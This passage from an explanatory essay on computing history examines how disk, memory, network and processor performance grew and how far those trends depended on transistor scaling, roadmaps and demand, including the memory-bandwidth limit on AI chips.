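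The growth rates in each period fit this account. Hennessy and colleagues put disk density growth at about 30% a year before 1990 and 60% a year after that, rising to 100% a year in 1996. Growth fell to 40% a year between 2004 and 2011, and for the past decade it has been under 5% a year, so density now takes about fifteen years or more to double.

The latest slowdown has a magnetic cause. Each bit covers many grains, and grains below a certain size can flip from heat alone, which erases the data. A coating that holds its magnetisation more firmly prevents this, but a tiny head cannot produce a field strong enough to write on it. Some drives solve this problem by warming each spot with a laser as they write, but they reached the market only in the mid-2020s. In the meantime manufacturers added platters, and ten now fit into a drive one inch high.

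The cost per gigabyte of disk storage fell exponentially for about thirty years, until the 2011 floods in Thailand, and was comparatively flat for the next few years. Around 2011 flash memory cost 15 to 25 times as much per bit as disk, and Hennessy and colleagues now put the figure at three to five times.

In flash, the chip storage in phones and most new servers, each cell is a transistor that traps charge and keeps it when the power is off. Since about 2013, makers have increased capacity mainly by stacking layers of cells rather than shrinking them. Ma and Patterson report that flash capacity still doubles every three years, much faster than DRAM capacity now grows.

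### Cables and optical fibre

Ethernet, the usual standard for connecting computers within a building, started at 10 megabits a second in 1978. It reached 100 megabits 17 years later, 100,000 after another 15 years, and 800,000 about 15 years after that, in the mid-2020s. Its speed grew by about 15% a year in the first period, 58% in the second and 15% in the third. The dates of standards are a crude guide to the technology, because a committee decides when to publish each one and how much to raise the speed.

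Part of the early gain in Ethernet speed came from a change of layout. Machines on the first Ethernet took turns sending on one shared cable, whereas later machines each have their own line to a switch, so many can send at once. Most of the rest came from chips that have faster transistors and can recover a signal from a noisy wire.

Long-distance links depend much more on optics. A laser sends light pulses down a glass fibre that is clear enough for about 1% of the light to survive 100 kilometres. Early systems needed repeaters every few dozen kilometres to turn the fading light back into an electrical signal and send it on with a new laser. In the 1990s engineers replaced these repeaters with optical amplifiers, short lengths of fibre that contain the element erbium and boost the light directly.

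An amplifier of this kind boosts many wavelengths at once, whereas an old repeater needed separate electronics for each one. This made it cheaper to add capacity to a cable. With amplifiers, an operator could send 80 wavelengths, each carrying its own data, through a fibre that used to carry one, without changing the equipment along the route. At 10 gigabits a second per wavelength, the fibre could carry 800 gigabits a second.

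The next tenfold gain came largely from transistors. From about 2010, receivers began to measure the phase of the light wave as well as its brightness, which allows more data per pulse. Fibre distorts such signals badly, so a signal-processing chip has to undo the distortion as the data arrives. No chip in the 1990s was fast enough and ran cool enough to do this. With the new chips, each wavelength carried 100 gigabits a second, and the same 80 wavelengths together carried 8,000.

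### Bandwidth grew much faster than latency

The speed figures so far are mostly bandwidths. Latency, the time one request takes, improved far less in every family. The table uses milestones from Hennessy and colleagues, with Patterson's figure for the first disk.

| | Period | Bandwidth | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | 1978 to mid-2020s | 80,000 times better | 50 times better |
| Processor | 1982–2021 | 45,000 times | 64 times |
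| Memory module | 1980–2021 | 3,900 times | 5 times |
| Disk | 1983–2021 | 475 times | 4 times |

The disk entry slightly understates the improvement in latency, because makers now favour large drives that spin more slowly. A fast model from 2016 had improved about nine times in latency. By about 2010, bandwidth had already improved far more than latency across all four technologies. Processors and networks had gained 10,000 to 25,000 times in bandwidth and 30 to 80 times in latency, while memory and disks had gained 300 to 1,200 times in bandwidth and 6 to 8 times in latency. Since then, bandwidth has kept growing and latency has hardly improved.

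Patterson summarized the early data in a rule of thumb that latency improves by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4 in the time bandwidth doubles. Bandwidth therefore grows by at least the square of the improvement in latency.

Latency has improved less than bandwidth, and distance is the hardest cause to overcome. Light in glass travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message from New York to London needs roughly 28 milliseconds each way, and no future chip will shorten that. The long wires inside a DRAM chip cause a similar delay on a smaller scale. Moore's law also helps bandwidth more than latency, because extra transistors and pins let a chip do more things at once but don't make any one of them finish sooner.

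Reducing latency often raises bandwidth too, but raising bandwidth does not necessarily reduce latency. When disk makers raised the spin rate from 3,600 to 15,000 turns a minute, the average wait for the right spot on the disk fell from 8.3 to 2.0 milliseconds, and data passed the head about four times as fast. Packing 56 times as many bits into an inch of track raised bandwidth but did not shorten the wait. Some methods of raising bandwidth even lengthen the wait, because keeping a line always busy means requests have to queue. Patterson adds that companies spend more on improving bandwidth because customers find a big bandwidth number easier to understand.

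Designers can compensate for slow memory with caches, and they devoted many transistors to them. Of the 211 million transistors in Intel's Itanium 2 processor, about 85% served as cache. Patterson estimated that about 1% of the chip's area changed data and the rest moved or stored it. Transistor scaling therefore shortened the average wait for data, but only by speeding up access to data already in the cache.

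### The processor-memory gap in AI chips

The gap between how fast a chip can calculate and how fast it can fetch data from memory matters most for AI, because a language model is too large for any cache. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights, the numbers set in training, from memory.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that sits next to an AI processor, can limit how fast a model generates text. Ma and Patterson list a rise in bandwidth from 128 gigabytes a second per stack in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026, or 24% a year, though Samsung's HBM4 is faster than the 2026 figure. Nvidia's Rubin processor has eight stacks, which gives about 16,400 gigabytes a second in total at the listed rate. If a model's weights fill 400 gigabytes and every token needs all of them, the processor can read them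 41 times a second, so no user will get more than 41 tokens a second however fast the arithmetic is. Serving many users at once lets them share each reading but does not raise that limit. The limit is higher for models that need only part of their weights for each token.

How fast the gap is widening depends on what you measure. Ma and Patterson report that, between 2012 and 2022, 64-bit calculations per second on Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, so the gap grew nearly fivefold in a decade. Patterson's figures for ordinary processors imply a similar rate, fivefold a decade, for the 1980s and 1990s.

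*AI and Memory Wall* (2024) gives a much larger figure, with the gap between calculation speed and memory bandwidth widening about 24-fold a decade. Over twenty years, peak calculations per second rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold. Most of the disagreement probably comes from the precision of the numbers used. AI chips mostly work with short, imprecise numbers, which take much less silicon than 64-bit ones, and their speed on such numbers has risen faster.

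The larger estimate is also close to an older one. In 1998 Dally and Poulton estimated that raw computing capability grew 71% a year and off-chip bandwidth 28%, according to the OpenPOWER Foundation slides. *AI and Memory Wall* gives rates that work out to 73% and 26%. The match is partly luck, since Dennard scaling ended in between and designers kept computing capability growing by other means. But memory bandwidth is still limited by much the same thing, the number and speed of connections that can leave a chip.

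Moving data also takes energy. On 7-nanometre chips, fetching a 32-bit number from DRAM takes nearly 200,000 times as much energy as adding two 8-bit numbers, according to Hennessy and colleagues. Better transistors have reduced the energy needed for the addition, but only slightly reduced it for the fetch.

Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid the problem with chips that kept everything in fast on-chip memory. Language models soon outgrew these chips, and both companies had to add external DRAM. The usual remedy is more HBM, but its price rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to build. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that shortages of HBM and of the packaging that connects it to the processor have repeatedly limited AI chip production.

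One proposal is to stack flash in the same way. A stack would hold about ten times as much as HBM with similar read bandwidth, but each read would take microseconds instead of tens of nanoseconds, and repeated writing would wear it out. It could store a model's weights, which do not change while the model is in use, but not the working data that changes with every token. Like most earlier gains in memory, it would increase capacity and bandwidth but worsen latency.

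### Which gains came from transistors

Transistor scaling directly drove the gains in calculations per second, per dollar and per kilowatt-hour, and all three slowed as scaling became harder between about 2000 and 2015. DRAM capacity followed the same pattern for its first twenty years, after which the capacitor became harder to shrink than the transistor.

Memory bandwidth, flash capacity and network speed improved partly because of Moore's law. Each needed faster or more numerous transistors, but also wider connections, stacked layers or better optics.

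Disk density, the light path of a fibre and delays caused by distance hardly depend on Moore's law. For disks, the best evidence is that density doubled every year in the late 1990s while transistor counts doubled about every two years, so transistors cannot have determined how fast disks improved.

Counts of the world's equipment give a similar ranking. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, estimate that between 1986 and 2007 the capacity of all general-purpose computers grew by 61% a year, two-way telecommunication by 28% and storage by 25%. These rates also reflect how many devices people bought. The storage figure understates the growth of disks, because the 1986 stock consisted mostly of paper, vinyl records and analogue tape, so growth in digital storage had little effect on the total until digital storage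 exceeded those older media.

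## How closely the trends moved together

Processors, memory, disks and communication links all improved exponentially for decades, although smaller transistors contributed very different amounts to each. Their shared rise on a logarithmic chart is very weak evidence of a common cause, because any two quantities that rise steadily appear to move together.

### Why rising trends always correlate

The usual correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two quantities tend to be above their own averages at the same time. A steadily rising series is below its average in the early years and above it in the later ones, so two such series correlate strongly whatever they measure. If both grow exactly exponentially, the correlation between their logarithms is exactly 1, even if one doubles every year and the other every century. Random deviations lower the correlation only slightly.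 If one measure doubles every two years and another every five, and each typically strays half a doubling from its trend, independently of the other, the correlation between their logarithms over thirty years is still about 0.95.

*On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) recounts that in 1926 the statistician Udny Yule found a correlation of 0.95 between two unrelated series, the Church of England's share of marriages and the death rate in England and Wales from 1866 to 1911. In *Population size predicts lexical diversity, but so does the mean sea level* (2015), Koplenig and Müller-Spitzer generated 10,000 random series with an upward drift and compared each with the global mean sea level. More than half had a correlation with sea level above 0.75. When they compared year-to-year changes instead, the average correlation was zero and the largest was 0.37.

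Two unrelated series often correlate strongly even without a steady trend, if each wanders at random with every step independent of the last. According to *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026), this happens even with distance correlation, a measure designed to detect any kind of dependence. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that a match between two irregular series is much better evidence of a real link than an equally close match between two simple trends. For computing, the irregularities that matter are the bends in the trend lines, where growth sped up or slowed down.

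The better test is therefore whether growth rates rise and fall together. A measure's growth in a given year is log y(t) − log y(t − 1), and taking this difference removes the steady trend that produces the false match. The test is hard to run on computing data because new records arrive at irregular intervals, sometimes years apart, and an error in one year's figure distorts two successive growth rates. Averages over five or ten years are more reliable but leave only a handful of observations.

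### A simple model of a shared driver

Let D(t) be the number of times transistor density has doubled by year t. The performance y of measure i can then be written as

log₂ yᵢ(t) = aᵢ + sᵢ × D(t) + gᵢ × t + eᵢ(t)

Here aᵢ is a constant that sets the starting level. The sensitivity sᵢ is the number of doublings that the measure gains from one doubling of density. The measure's own trend gᵢ covers everything unrelated to transistors, such as better disk heads, and eᵢ is noise. Subtracting one year from the next gives the growth rate:

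yearly growth = sᵢ × (yearly growth of D) + gᵢ + change in noise

The table shows how fast two invented measures, one similar to a processor and one similar to a disk, would grow if density doubled every three years at first and then every two. Growth is in doublings per year, with the percentage in brackets.

| | Sensitivity | Own trend | Density doubles every 3 years | Density doubles every 2 years |
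|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor-like | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.60 (52%) | 0.85 (80%) |
| Disk-like | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 (52%) | 0.65 (57%) |

Before transistor growth changes, both measures grow at 52% a year and their lines are parallel, although transistors supply five-sixths of the growth in one and one-sixth in the other. The lines diverge only after the change, when the first measure's growth rate rises by 0.25 doublings a year and the second's by 0.05. These increases differ by a factor of five because the first measure is five times as sensitive to transistor growth.

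A long period in which Moore's law keeps a constant pace gives almost no information about what it drives, because the data show only the combined growth from transistor scaling and other sources. To separate the two, researchers need periods when the pace of scaling changed. They also have to assume that the other sources of progress did not change at the same time, but this assumption fails for disks in the 1990s.

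*The Role of Semiconductor Inputs in IT Hardware Price Decline* (Aizcorbe, Flamm and Khurshid, 2001) uses the manufacturer's costs to estimate how much a finished product's price responds to chip prices, without waiting for a bend in the trend. If chips get 10% cheaper, the price of the equipment falls by 10% multiplied by the share of chips in variable cost, the part of the cost that rises with each unit made. Profit margins, other parts and the manufacturer's own improvements have separate effects on the price.

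### A century of storing, moving and processing information

The longest series come from a database published in 2006 in Koh and Magee's *A functional approach for studying technological progress*. They grouped technologies by whether they store information, move it or transform it by calculation, so that a series could continue when one device replaced another. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each measure, which assumes a constant growth rate. A second paper, from 2008, applied the method to energy and compared the results. Koh and Magee estimated that information technology improved by 19% to 37% a year. They found no sudden breaks in capability, even when a new device displaced an old one, and described the improvement as "continual—if not continuous".

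This is good evidence against very large steps but weaker evidence against small ones, because the series have many missing years. When two records are five years apart, a leap in one year looks the same as steady progress over all five. The evidence also doesn't show that the measures moved together. If each had its own constant rate, the data would contain no bends, and the model above could not distinguish a shared driver from six unrelated trends.

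Koh and Magee's regression treated each deviation from the trend line as independent of the one before, but the deviations were related and the trend was curved. Nagy and colleagues allowed for both in their reanalysis and rejected a constant growth rate for all six series. In their formula, a shape parameter λ of zero gives an ordinary exponential, and a negative λ makes the doubling time shrink by 0.69 × |λ| years every year. At λ = −0.2, the doubling time would fall by about 1.4 years per decade. They estimated a negative λ for all six series. Taken literally, the formula implies that the doubling time eventually reaches zero and performance becomes infinite, so it must fail at some point. The estimated dates for reaching zero were too uncertain to be useful.

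The speeding up of all six measures is weak evidence of a shared driver, because growth rates that all drift upwards for a century will correlate whatever the cause, just as the trends themselves do. Bends at the same date would be more persuasive. Nagy and colleagues let a computer choose the best break date for each series, to avoid human bias, but they did not interpret these dates as technological revolutions. They also warned that once a researcher allows one change of trend, there is no reason to rule out more.

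The early dates are a bigger problem for Moore's law. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century, but the integrated circuit dates from 1958–59. In the model, D stays at zero until then, so every earlier gain must have come from the measures' own trends or an older common driver. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, calculates that information processing had already improved about ten-million-fold before Moore's forecast, which continued a trend about fifty years old. Nordhaus, an economist who studied the same history, places a major break around the Second World War, so the earlier growth was probably uneven. Magee also counts more than 40 long exponential trends in different technologies, with growth rates from about 1% to 45% a year, so exponential progress is common and does not require transistors.

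Transistor scaling could explain why growth was faster after 1960 than before. But growth was already speeding up when chips arrived, so simply comparing the two periods overstates the effect of scaling. However, scaling may have replaced older sources of progress as they ran out, in which case it contributed more than the change in growth suggests. The long series is not enough to tell whether this happened.

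### The acceleration of the mid-1990s

The mid-1990s offer a sharper test, because the pace of transistor scaling changed then. Jorgenson's *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* reports that chip prices began falling much faster in 1994 and 1995. It attributes this to the chip industry's shift from a three-year product cycle to a two-year one, which shortened process generations as in the invented example. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, whom Jorgenson cites, tested chip prices for breaks. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell about 30% a year from 1988 to 1994, 63% a year from 1994 to 2001 and 40% a year from 2001 to 2004. DRAM prices show a similar break at the end of 1995, though less clearly because gluts and shortages make them swing.

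Prices are an imperfect measure of technological progress because they also depend on profit margins. For DRAM, shrinking margins account for most of the acceleration in price declines, and a faster fall in the cost per transistor accounts for the rest. For processors, more of the acceleration seems to come from technology. Aizcorbe, in *Why are semiconductor price indexes falling so fast*, finds that narrower margins explain only about 6 percentage points of a 24% quarterly fall in Intel's prices between 1993 and 1999, and attributes virtually all of the change after 1995 to faster gains in quality.

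It is less certain when transistor scaling moved to a two-year cycle. A later edition of the chip industry's roadmap moved the start to 1998, three years after the price break, while the dates when new chip-printing equipment entered production suggest 1993 or 1994. Price declines slowed after 2001 even though the cycle did not lengthen, and Intel's production cost per transistor fell steadily by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. The rate at which chip prices fall can therefore change while the pace of transistor scaling stays the same.

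To avoid the problem with prices, Pillai, in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (2013), measures how fast processors run programs and separates the contribution of the firms that build chip-making equipment from that of Intel, which designs the processors. In this model, as under Dennard's rules, each transistor gets faster in proportion to the reduction in its length, and more of them fit on a chip. Intel could also make the chip larger, but the share of defective chips rises steeply with area, so the most profitable choice is to keep the area constant. The number of transistors then grows as the square of the reduction in length. If performance rises with the number of transistors raised to the power α, a measure of design quality, then

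performance ∝ 1 / length^(1 + 2α)

The exponent 1 + 2α is a sensitivity like those in the shared-driver model, but measured against transistor length instead of density. Pillai estimates it separately for three periods.

| | 1971–1989 | 1990–2000 | 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance growth per year, Intel | 28.4% | 50.2% | 22.9% |
| Years between new process generations, Intel | 4.35 | about 2 | about 2 |
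| Design quality α | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Gain from halving transistor length | 4.2 times | 5.9 times | 2.4 times |

Between the first two periods, the equipment makers' rate of innovation rose by a factor of 2.13 and Intel's contribution by a factor of 1.24. Most of the acceleration therefore came from the equipment makers, which fits the explanation that a physical input sped up. This split is rough, because the two factors multiply to 2.6 while growth rose by a factor of 1.8. After 2000, the equipment makers' rate of innovation barely changed (a factor of 0.97) and Intel's contribution halved, which accounts for the whole slowdown.

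Pillai attributes the drop in sensitivity to overheating chips and to multicore designs that made poorer use of extra transistors. Part of the drop is probably due to physics rather than design. The model assumes that transistors get proportionally faster as they get shorter, but processors could no longer use that extra speed once Dennard scaling ended and clock rates levelled off. Any speed lost this way appears in the estimates as worse design by Intel. Whatever the cause, the sensitivity fell by half, so a model in which each measure responds to transistor scaling by a fixed amount does not fit processors across the whole period.

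### How far the acceleration spread

Computer prices also began to fall faster in 1995. Jorgenson describes them as following chip prices "in much attenuated form", as the cost formula implies, since chips make up less than half the cost of a computer. Aizcorbe and colleagues estimate that chips were 30% to 45% of the variable cost of computers, and that the prices of the kinds of chips computer makers bought fell 32% a year from 1992 to 1999. Multiplying the two implies that falling chip prices alone cut the cost of a computer by roughly 10% to 14% a year.

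How much of the technological improvement in computers comes from chips depends heavily on chips' share of a computer's cost. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Kenneth Flamm calculated that chips account for about half of the improvement if that share is 15% to 20%, and for nearly all of it if the share is 40%. He added that official figures probably understate the improvement in computers, so other sources must have contributed.

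The link also appears over longer periods. *Automation, productivity, and innovation in information technology* (Pillai, 2022) finds that the fall in computer prices and the growth in processor performance both slowed in every decade except the 1990s. Agreement between growth rates is better evidence than agreement between levels, but this finding rests on a few ten-year averages. The link may also have weakened. According to Semiconductor Digest's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel measured processor prices against actual performance and found that prices kept falling rapidly after the mid-2000s, contrary to the official index. If they are right, slower processor progress cannot explain why computer prices fell more slowly in those years.

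Disks and optical fibre also began improving faster in the 1990s, mainly because of better magnetic heads and optical amplifiers. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* reports that disk capacity rose 1,000-fold within about fifteen years, or about 58% a year, a rate that Moore called "flabbergasting". A speaker at a National Academies meeting noted that cost per bit was falling faster for magnetic storage than for chips. Jorgenson reports that from 1997, sending many wavelengths down one fibre doubled its capacity every 6 to 12 months, which was also faster than chips were improving. So four families of technology accelerated within a few years of one another, and in two of them the main cause was something other than better transistors.

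### One input, complementary demand or a growing economy

The simplest explanation for the trends moving together is a single physical input. Unlike the other explanations, this one implies that each measure should respond in proportion to how much it depends on the newest transistors. The best evidence for this comes from the chip market. In 1999, chip makers used leading-edge processes for about 90% of their microprocessor wafer area, a little under half of their memory area and, by the industry's own (admittedly poor) classification, none of their analogue chips. Prices fell fastest for processors and memory and barely at all for the most mature types. Computer makers bought mainly processors and memory, while makers of communications equipment bought a broader mix, whose prices fell only 12% to 15% a year. Aizcorbe and colleagues conclude that this difference is large enough to explain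 why computers got cheaper so much faster than communications equipment. General growth and strong demand don't easily explain the gap, because both industries bought their chips in the same economy and at the start of the same internet boom.

Complementary demand is a more plausible explanation for the progress in disks and fibre. Suppose a job takes 60 seconds of calculation and 40 seconds of waiting for a disk. A disk twice as fast saves 20 seconds, or 20% of the time. If a new processor calculates ten times as fast, the job takes 46 seconds, and the same faster disk now saves 43%. Progress in one component makes progress in the others more valuable, so customers will pay more for improved components and manufacturers have a reason to spend more on research.

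If demand always had a strong effect on the slowest component, that component would tend to catch up. Disk density caught up in the 1990s, but memory latency never did. Demand probably speeds up a technology only when its engineers already have a way to improve it.

Price and quantity together help separate demand from supply. Stronger demand alone raises prices and margins, whereas cheaper production lowers them. After 1995, American firms bought far more information technology while its prices fell faster, which suggests cheaper supply. This evidence is less decisive over a decade, because strong sales can pay for research that later cuts costs. Pillai tests a demand explanation for processors directly. In the model, a boom would lead Intel to adopt new equipment more often but in smaller steps, without changing average growth. Yet each new generation in the 1990s still shrank transistors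 to about 0.7 times their previous length, and growth rose for ten years. The model takes the equipment makers' rate of innovation as given, however, so the test cannot detect whether high demand for chips raised that rate, as it may have.

In the same economies and over similar periods, information technologies improved by 19% to 37% a year and energy technologies by 3% to 13%, according to Koh and Magee. General economic growth could lift every technology at once by providing more research money and customers, so it does not easily explain this gap. Koh and Magee attribute the gap partly to information technology being modular, which lets engineers improve its parts separately. Research spending does not explain it either. Magee compares three industries that each spent $125 million to $150 million on research in 1965. By 2004, drug makers spent $51 billion, but drug performance had improved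 by less than 1% a year. Chip makers spent $28 billion and chips had improved by 35% a year, while turbine makers spent $9 billion and turbines had improved by 4%.

These comparisons concern how fast each technology grew, and a growing economy might still affect when they speed up. Cummins and Violante (2002) find that the quality of American equipment and software improved by 4% a year in the postwar period and by more than 6% in the 1990s, with an acceleration in every industry. They take this as a sign that information technology is useful everywhere, which would mean that computing caused the wider acceleration. Jorgenson supports this view by observing that industries producing information technology earned less than 5% of national income but supplied nearly half of the surge in productivity growth after 1995.

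The physical input is therefore the best-supported explanation for chips and for the part of computer prices that depends on them. Complementary demand may have helped disks and fibre speed up at the same time, but the timing could also be a coincidence. Such a coincidence occurred after 2004, when the disks' magnetic grains slowed growth in disk density at about the time heat stopped processor clock rates from rising.

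## Why progress came in small, regular steps

A shared input explains why several measures sped up and slowed down together, but not why the input advanced so evenly. By Pillai's count, Intel adopted fourteen generations of chip-making equipment between 1971 and 2008, and the length of a transistor fell from 10 micrometres to 0.045, a factor of 222. Up to 1995 each new length was between 0.5 and 0.8 times the last, and the next six were all between 0.69 and 0.72 times the last. Part of this later evenness probably comes from naming, since manufacturers came to choose generation names that were each about 0.7 times the one before. But it still needs explaining why none of the fourteen generations more than halved the length.

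### Averaging over many improvements

A new process generation combines many separate advances, such as finer printing, better insulators and tighter layouts, and bad luck with one tends to offset good luck with another. Suppose a generation consists of 25 improvements, each of which raises density by 3% on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 3 percentage points. Any one of them is a gamble that may well bring nothing, or 6%. Together they compound to about a doubling, since 1.03²⁵ is 2.1. If they vary independently, the spread of the total grows only with the square root of their number:

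total gain ≈ 25 × 3% = 75%

spread of the total ≈ √25 × 3% = 15%

The total therefore varies by only about a fifth. A ten-year jump would need a 64-fold gain in two years. In this example, that is more than 20 standard deviations above the average, so luck will almost certainly not produce it.

The arithmetic depends on the improvements being independent and similar in size. If one of them supplies half of the gain and is as uncertain as it is large, the spread is at least half of the total. Mild correlation has a similar effect. If all 25 share a budget or wait for the same new machine, and the correlation between any two is 0.2, the spread rises from a fifth of the total to nearly half.

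*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a model of when a technology improves smoothly. A product has many components, each with its own cost. At each attempt, engineers pick a component at random, try new costs for it and the components that depend on it, and keep the change only if the group's total cost falls. When four components tied for the slowest rate of improvement, the product's total cost fell steadily. When a single component improved more slowly than the rest, it came to account for most of the cost. Engineers rarely managed to improve it but gained a lot when they did, so the total cost stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped. These results come from simulations and don't establish whether chips resemble the smooth case.

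The best direct evidence on chips is Moore's 1975 breakdown of the growth in components per chip, in which larger chips, finer lines and cleverer design each contributed a large factor. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, disputes the largest, the factor of 100 for cleverer design. The newest chip in Moore's chart stored 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components but used 64,000 in his calculation. With 32,000, the factor for cleverer design would be 50. Progress still came from several sources, but their shares are much less certain than Moore's figures suggest.

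Averaging across many improvements also evens out the size of gains more than their timing. A factory cannot run a new process until every essential step works, so the launch date depends on the last improvement to be ready, even if others are ready early.

### One device after another

Progress in one type of device tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It is slow while engineers learn to make the device, fast for some years, and slow again near a physical limit. Many such curves can together form a long exponential trend if a new type of device is ready each time an old one slows. Suppose each type improves eightfold over six years and then stops. If every successor arrives on time, performance doubles every two years on average. If one arrives three years late, performance ends up a factor of 2.8 below the old trend and stays that far behind, even if later successors are on time.

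Early integrated circuits used bipolar transistors, which are fast but draw a lot of current. In the 1970s NMOS, a simpler type that packs more densely, became standard in memory chips and microprocessors, and CMOS took over from it in the 1980s as heat became a problem. In 2007 Intel replaced the insulator and the gate material because the old insulator had become so thin that current leaked through it. Transistors with upright fins followed in 2011, and TSMC's N2 process uses stacked sheets. Pillai also lists the changes in Intel's equipment, from tools that press a stencil against the wafer, to projectors with ever shorter wavelengths of light, to methods that print one layer in two passes.

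Prices of digital bipolar chips show one of these curves flattening. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, calculates that their quality-adjusted prices rose by 0.6% a year between 1991 and 1999, while prices of microprocessors, which by then used CMOS, fell by 52% a year.

New devices tend to enter the performance record roughly where their predecessors stopped, most likely because manufacturers choose when to switch. A new device that performs worse than the established one stays in the laboratory or in a niche while the established one keeps improving. Manufacturers switch once the new device is better by enough to repay the cost of switching. Engineers had known about CMOS since 1963, for example, about two decades before it took over in processors. A new device therefore enters the record only at the changeover, when its lead is still small. A jump would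 require a device that is already far ahead when it first becomes practical.

Succession also explains why experts kept announcing the end of Moore's law too early, since they could see the limits of the current device more clearly than they could see its successor. According to Kevin Kelly's essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* on The Technium, IBM scientists predicted in 1978, and again in 1988, that the law had ten years left. Moore expected it to stop at the 250-nanometre generation, which the industry passed in 1997.

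When one technology reaches its limits, though, another may not continue the trend. The length of railway track in the United States doubled every decade for sixty years after 1830, then levelled off below 400,000 kilometres as travellers moved to roads and aircraft. Kelly argues that people start tracking a different measure once the old one flattens, as camera buyers did when they had enough pixels. But a trend that continues only because the measure changed was not smooth on the original measure. Processor clock rates stopped rising in the mid-2000s, and no later device has restarted their rise. For transistor density, Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's roadmap, reports an assessment that building circuits upwards will extend Moore's law from 2025 to at least 2040. That would be another change of device, and it would make heat harder to remove.

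### A forecast that became a target

Chip makers can't use a new type of transistor until the machines, chemicals and masks for making it exist, and different companies supply them. From the early 1990s the industry coordinated this work with a published schedule. The schedule grew out of SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers that the US government helped set up after a 1987 warning that the country was losing ground in chip manufacturing. The Defense Department paid half of its $200 million annual budget. Flamm recounts that in 1992 the consortium set out to cut the time between process generations from three years to two. In 1994 the industry issued its first official National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

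Hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked on the roadmap, which projected needs 15 years ahead, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). It listed what each generation would require and by when, and identified the parts nobody yet knew how to make so that firms could focus their research on them. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the international version ran until 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

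A shared schedule discourages companies from falling behind or getting far ahead. An equipment maker that is two years late misses a generation of sales, while one that is two years early finds few customers because the matching masks and chemicals do not exist yet. A chip maker that wanted to skip two generations would have to develop much of the supply chain alone.

The first roadmap assumed three years between generations, but the 250-nanometre generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted a two-year interval. Flamm, who as a government official helped to open SEMATECH to foreign firms, believes that coordination sped up innovation but grants that fiercer competition did too. Firms repeatedly called for a slower pace so that they could recover their costs, but none dared to slow down while rivals might not. In Pillai's model, even a firm that decides alone moves in regular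 steps. Changing equipment is expensive, so the firm profits most by waiting until its machines lag the best available ones by a fixed threshold. Each step is therefore about the same size, even without a roadmap.

Moore said in 1996 that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", and Carver Mead, who named it, attributes it to people's beliefs. Kelly objects that such trends often start before anyone notices them. Magnetic storage, for example, began its exponential growth in 1956, decades before anyone named a law for it. Kelly adds that belief has not produced a similar trend in solar panels, which he thought were not getting cheaper exponentially. But *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted an exponential decline to the cost of solar electricity from 1977 to 2009 and projected about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour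 for 2020. His point about timing still holds, since chips had followed Moore's trend for about thirty years before the first roadmap.

Company targets could change the pace of progress, at least for disks. IBM, which dominated the business, improved disk density by about 25% a year from 1956 to 1991, a rate that kept it comfortably profitable. Rivals with smaller disks were improving much faster, so in 1990 IBM set itself a goal of 60% a year. Better heads made that rate possible, but the target helped determine when it began.

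Tuomi rejects both readings and argues that Moore's law "never was valid" and so cannot have driven anything. Most of his evidence concerns prices. Memory chip prices fell 41% a year from 1974 to 1979 but only about 19% a year from 1986 to 1996. Microprocessor prices fell 12% in 1988 and 66% in 1995. Studies available around 1990 found that computer prices fell 20% to 30% a year, halving every 23 to 37 months. These figures are good evidence against the popular claim that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, but they do little to refute the two-year doubling of transistor counts, which stayed close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart for fifty years.

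Tuomi's point that the definition changed is stronger. In 1965 Moore counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, and in 1975 on the most complex chip available. A changing definition makes the law easier to satisfy. The order of events suggests that Moore's law was a forecast until about 1990 and a target after that. The target mostly determined when each generation of chips arrived, but it could not make a generation physically possible.

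### More research for the same doubling

Trial and error alone would not produce a constant doubling time. In the simplest version of McNerney and colleagues' model, a product has one component whose cost c lies between 0 and 1, and engineers try new designs at random. A new design beats the current one with probability c, and when it does, it cuts the cost by c/2 on average. The expected change per attempt is the product of the two:

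dc/dt = −c × c/2 = −c²/2

After many attempts the cost falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of attempts, so each halving takes about as many attempts as have already been made. If each component affects two others, each doubling of attempts lowers the cost by only about 20%, and halving it requires the total number of attempts to grow eightfold. Engineers working at a constant rate would therefore see progress keep slowing, and a steady trend requires ever more effort.

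Chip research fits this pattern. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that the doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their accounting rests on one identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

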